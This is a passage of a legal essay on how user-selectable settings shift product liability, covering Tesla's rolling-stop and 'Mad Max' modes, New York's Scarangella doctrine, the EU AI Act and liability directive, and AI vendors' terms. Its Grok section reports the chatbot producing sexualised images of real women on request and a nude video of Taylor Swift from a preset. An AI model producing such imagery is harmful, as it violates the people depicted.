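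NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022 to discuss the rolling-stop function, and Tesla decided on a recall the day after the second meeting. The recall covered 53,822 cars. Tesla put the share with the defect at 100%, so a car counted as defective even if its owner had never enabled rolling stops. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but it told owners in a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had decided a safety defect existed. By then it had disabled the function with a software update.

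Tesla made the recall voluntarily, so no court decided whether an option to break traffic law is a defect. The recall also didn't excuse drivers who had rolled through stop signs. But Tesla and the regulator dealt with the option itself, without waiting to see who used it or how carefully. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of retirement plans in *Hughes*, where offering good funds didn't excuse a plan for also offering bad ones.

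### "Fully responsible"

In October 2025, NHTSA questioned Tesla about a new driving profile called "Mad Max", which is faster than the others. Some drivers had reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits. Tesla had reposted a description that said the mode weaves through traffic and recommended it to people running late. The mode Tesla promoted is close to an example imagined by Clatterbuck and colleagues, in which a car speeds because its owner hates being late.

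Shepardson reported in *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* that NHTSA had asked Tesla for more information and added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". The statement makes more sense as a reminder about traffic law than as a claim that Tesla has no responsibility, since NHTSA would then have had no reason to question the company. A driver has to keep to the speed limit whatever the software does, even though Tesla has duties of its own.

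NHTSA was already investigating FSD. According to the agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), it opened the case on 7 October, covering about 2.88 million cars. The case began with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car ran a red light and then crashed. NHTSA said FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the driver is responsible.

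By December, NHTSA knew of 62 complaints, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Faces Tough Questions From US Regulator As FSD Probe Widens* (2025). These reports concern FSD in general, so they can't show how dangerous Mad Max is. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) that it would assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. Changing the profile wouldn't fix a car that fails to see a red light, but a car that speeds in Mad Max may be doing what the profile allows. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need to know which profile was on and what Tesla had designed it to do.

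Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. The company said it could process about ten incidents a week and asked for until 23 February for some of them. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records a further partial extension on 4 March. The agency doesn't appear to have published any finding about Mad Max by December 2026. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* describes the escalation of a different investigation, into how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and dust.

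Tesla also runs taxis with no human driver. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) shows that on 9 October the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that these cars speed near schools. The petition's supporting evidence is three links to video footage. If the allegation is true, there will be no driver to take full responsibility, and questions about why the cars drive at that speed will have to go to Tesla.

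### Grok's "spicy" mode and the requests on X

A setting was also part of a dispute over Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which could turn a still image into a short video. Users could choose a preset for the video, such as "spicy", which made it more sexual.

A reporter for The Verge tested xAI's "spicy" video preset by first asking for pictures of Taylor Swift celebrating at a festival. She then picked "spicy" for one of the pictures and got a video in which Swift took off her clothes. The reporter hadn't asked for nudity in words. xAI had decided what the preset would do to a picture and had allowed it to work on an image of a recognisable person. The company's acceptable use policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, so a user could break the policy by selecting a preset that xAI offered.

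The much larger dispute that began around the new year was mostly about written requests that didn't need "spicy" mode. On the social network X, people replied to photos of women by asking Grok to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. That estimate covers images on X, so it doesn't measure the harm caused by the video preset.

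In its public replies, the company stressed what users had done. On 3 January 2026, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Later that month he added that Grok generates images only when a user asks. A man who asks Grok to undress a colleague is to blame for asking, but xAI had trained the model to comply, and X had let it post the pictures publicly.

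X first limited image requests on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced measures to stop Grok's account there from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. The measures covered all users, including subscribers. If X could block these edits in January, it has to explain why it released the feature without the block.

Regulators mostly examined the companies' conduct. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. Two weeks later, the European Commission opened one into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its network. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Authorities could still prosecute users where making or sharing such images was a crime.

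California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, connected the two ways of making images when he announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January, pointing out that the company had built a "spicy" mode and used it in its marketing. This is a reasonable use of the setting as evidence, because it suggests that xAI knew its product could make sexual content and saw this as a selling point. It doesn't show that the mode produced the images on X.

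Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate the part of the case about how the standalone Grok service had created illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover all chatbots. This limit did not depend on how much control xAI had, so a company can design and advertise a setting without having to explain it to a particular regulator.

### The bus without an alarm

An American rule about optional safety equipment is closer to the medicines developer's defence that the father chose the setting. It comes from *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses*, which New York's highest court decided in 1999. A school bus had reversed into another driver in the bus company's yard. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded whenever a bus reversed, but the company had turned it down because the alarms were noisy and people lived nearby. The company told its drivers to use their horns instead.

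New York normally holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective designs, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The court made an exception for optional safety equipment. DiFiore, in *Fasolas v Bobcat of New York, Inc*, a 2019 decision of the same court, restates its three conditions:

- The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and knows that the safety feature is available.
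- There are normal circumstances of use in which the product isn't unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
- The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of doing without it, given how the buyer plans to use the product.

If all three hold, the buyer is better placed than the manufacturer to decide, and the buyer's "well-considered decision" to go without the feature excuses the manufacturer. The injured driver lost her design claim because of her employer's choice. She couldn't simply sue her employer instead, because workers' compensation law shielded it from direct liability for injuries to its staff.

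The court applied the conditions more strictly ten years later. *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (Pigott, 2009) concerns a warehouse worker who was standing on the hinged lip of a dock leveller, a ramp between a loading dock and a lorry. When the lorry pulled away, the lip dropped and he fell. His employer knew dock levellers well and had declined to buy a device that would have held the lorry in place.

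The court still let his design claim go ahead, because the sellers hadn't shown that the ramp was reasonably safe in normal use without the device. The evidence against them included the manufacturer's sales brochure, which called the gap between dock and lorry a "Danger Zone" and warned that a lorry could creep forward even with its brakes on and its wheels chocked.

Judge Smith, who dissented, thought the majority had overruled *Scarangella* "without saying so". The cheapest device would have added more than 50% to the price of the ramp, and the employer doubted it would work well at its warehouse. Smith thought it was enough that some buyers could safely do without the device, and that buyers should decide for themselves whether they could.

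*Fasolas* concerned responsibility when the buyer hands the product to somebody else. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader, and a tree came through its open cab and killed him. The loader cost about $22,000, and a protective door would have cost the rental company another $800 to $1,000. The lower courts refused to consider the *Scarangella* exception. The intermediate appeal court reasoned that the company was renting the loader to people it couldn't control.

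The highest court disagreed. It noted that a rental company may know its customers well and can refuse to rent a machine for an unsuitable job. It ordered a new trial of the claim against the manufacturer, but didn't decide whether the exception protected the manufacturer. Judge Rivera dissented because the evidence didn't show that the renter knew enough to weigh the risk of going without the door. She would have excused the manufacturer only if the final user, or a company in the supply chain that controlled how the loader was used, had been able to weigh that risk.

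Only a handful of states have explicitly adopted New York's *Scarangella* rule, according to FBT Gibbons' *When Buyers Choose and Manufacturers Pay*, an April 2026 survey by defence lawyers who want more courts to adopt it. New Jersey, Minnesota and Alabama generally don't let a manufacturer leave decisions about necessary safety features to the buyer. Michigan and several other states weigh the likelihood and severity of the injury against the practicality of a safer design. Iowa accepts the rule only if the product has several uses and the safety feature would interfere with some of them.

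### Three conditions and a slider

No part of *Scarangella* was about software, but its conditions are a useful test of the medicines slider.

| Condition | School bus | Dock leveller | Medicines slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows the product and the safety option | Yes, the company had long experience of running buses | Yes, the sellers and the worker agreed on this | Perhaps true of the advice firm, but not of the father |
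| The product is reasonably safe in some normal use without the option | Yes, the buses reversed only in the yard | The sellers hadn't shown this | Doubtful, since parents will normally ask about doses for children |
| The buyer can weigh the risk | Yes, the company knew its yard, drivers and neighbours | The court didn't need to decide | Only if the developer has shared its test results |

The developer would have a weak case if the father counted as the buyer. He knew that a more cautious setting existed, but he didn't know that the assistant would stop asking about age. New York Appellate Digest's *The Defective-Design Cause of Action Against the Sellers of a Truck* reports that in 2021 a New York appeal court revived a claim over a lorry without a reversing alarm because the lorry's buyer said he hadn't known he could get one. The father's case differs slightly because he had seen the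 slider, but seeing a control labelled "cautious" falls well short of the thorough knowledge that the rule requires.

The developer would have a stronger argument if it treated the advice firm as the buyer. Like the rental company in *Fasolas*, the firm knows what its customers want and can decide which settings to give them. Under the majority's reasoning, the exception might apply even though the firm wasn't going to take the medicine. Under Rivera's reasoning, the firm's knowledge would help the developer only if the firm controlled how parents used the assistant, but the firm had given that control to the parents.

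The dock leveller case also suggests a legal risk for a developer that publishes a table showing how often each setting skips the question about age. The table would help customers make an informed choice, but it could also help an injured child's lawyer prove that the assistant is dangerous in normal use, as the brochure helped the warehouse worker. That might tempt a developer to publish less. But the brochure was damaging because it described a serious risk in ordinary use, and a developer whose tests reveal such a risk would do better to make the assistant ask for the child's age at every setting than to hide the risk.

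That solution shows how a slider differs from an alarm or a door. A bus company that refuses an alarm saves money and spares its neighbours some noise. A question about age has almost no drawbacks, so there is much less to weigh against the danger of leaving it out. Under Iowa's version of the rule, the developer would also have to explain which use of the assistant the question would interfere with.

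American courts haven't settled when an AI system counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A court could treat a wrong dose as either a design defect or an expressed idea. The family's best argument would probably be that the developer designed an assistant that didn't ask for essential information.

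### When a deployer takes over as provider

The European Union's AI Act gives most duties to the provider, which is usually the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. A deployer has fewer duties. If the system is high-risk, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. Somebody who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes isn't a deployer, so the father has no duties under the Act.

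Article 25 treats another company as the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

An employer that set up a general-purpose chatbot to screen job applicants could become a provider in this last way, because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The original provider would then no longer count as the provider of that system. It would still have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

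Moving a slider won't usually count as a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A developer that supplies a range of thresholds for screening applicants should have assessed the whole range. An employer that picks a threshold within it is using the system as planned, so the developer remains the provider. If the employer manages to set a threshold outside the range, and the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, the employer may become the provider.

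The rule therefore rewards a developer for defining precisely which settings it offers. The developer can't easily blame a deployer for choosing a setting that the developer has assessed and documented. If the developer leaves the limits vague, the parties will argue about what it had planned.

These provisions have little practical effect yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own EU safety rules. The Act mainly sets duties that regulators enforce, so someone who wants compensation for an injury needs a different law.

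### Defects under the new European liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage. A court can presume some of this if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

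A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider its design, instructions, labelling and reasonably foreseeable use. A developer that labels one end of a slider "helpful" can foresee that people will choose that end. Under the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, and a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. The developer could still argue that a particular setting was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, but showing that the father selected it wouldn't be enough to win.

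The directive also takes account of how long the manufacturer keeps control of a product. Under the older rules, a manufacturer could often escape liability by showing that a defect had probably appeared after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change it at any time. If an update made the assistant stop asking about age at a setting where it used to ask, the developer would be responsible for the update even though the user hadn't moved the slider.

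A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. The advice firm might therefore be liable if it removed the developer's safeguards without permission. If the firm built the developer's model into its own assistant with the developer's agreement, the firm could be liable to the daughter for the assistant, and the developer for a defective component. She could then claim full compensation from either.

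Under the directive, a court may reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so if the father had taken the wrong dose himself, his choice of setting might have reduced his compensation. But he is a third party to his daughter's claim, and a court can't reduce what the developer owes her even if a third party contributed to her injury. The developer might be able to seek a contribution from him under national law, but that wouldn't reduce what she receives.

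She would still face the objection that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours when the author had meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from what counts as a product.

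A developer could argue that a wrong dose is just bad information. The family could reply that a newspaper prints the same sentence for everyone, while the assistant produced its answer by a process the developer designed, and that the defect was in that process. The family's argument seems stronger, especially if tests show that the assistant asks about age at one setting but not at another. Courts have not yet decided the question under the new directive.

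### What the contracts assign

Developers also try to settle responsibility in advance through their terms. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individual users made them responsible for their content and for checking the accuracy of output before relying on it. The terms also generally limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous year. Anthropic's commercial terms similarly made deployers responsible for deciding whether an output suited their purpose and whether a person should review it first.

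OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all promised to protect many of their business customers against copyright and similar claims over the output. The exceptions to these promises show how a setting can shift responsibility by contract:

- OpenAI's promise didn't apply if the customer or its users had disabled, ignored or failed to use relevant filters or safety features.
- Google Cloud had a similar exception for customers who disregarded, disabled or circumvented filters and other tools for responsible use.
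- Anthropic's exceptions concerned other things, such as modifying an output or combining it with somebody else's technology.

The difference between "disabled" and "failed to use" could matter a great deal. A deployer that leaves Gemini's adjustable filters at their default of Off has failed to use them without disabling anything. Under wording like OpenAI's, it could lose its protection if the filters were relevant to the claim.

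These promises covered intellectual property, so they wouldn't help the advice firm with the daughter's injury. The contracts left the customer with most other risks of using the output. That may be fair between two companies if the customer has lawyers and can test the system. It is harder to defend for a father who accepted the terms on his phone and could not negotiate them or change how the developer measured caution.

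### People who never signed

A contract binds the people who agree to it. The firm can promise to bear the cost of any claim, and the father can accept a limit on his own claim, but neither agreement waives the daughter's. She has no contract with the developer. That would once have been a problem, because courts used to let people sue a manufacturer for carelessness only if they had bought the product from it. Rivera, dissenting in *Fasolas*, recounts how New York's highest court abandoned that requirement in 1916, in a case against the car maker Buick. Under that ruling, a manufacturer could owe a duty to people it had never dealt with if its product was likely to endanger life when made carelessly.

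The European directive forbids companies to limit or exclude their liability to the injured person by contract. The AI Act leaves a little more room for private agreements. When a company puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system, the two can agree to divide the provider's duties differently. But a regulator doesn't have to accept a contract declaring that nobody is the provider.

Even in New York, the bus driver lost her design claim because of her employer's knowledge and circumstances, and no contract had waived her rights. A clause making the employer responsible for safety equipment wouldn't have met the court's conditions if the employer had known less about buses or if the buses had been dangerous in normal use.

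Contracts matter more once the injured person has been compensated. Suppose a court orders the developer to pay the daughter €60,000, and the advice firm has agreed by contract to reimburse the developer for claims like hers. The developer pays her and then claims the money from the firm. If the firm has only €10,000 left, the developer loses the other €50,000, and the daughter keeps the full €60,000.
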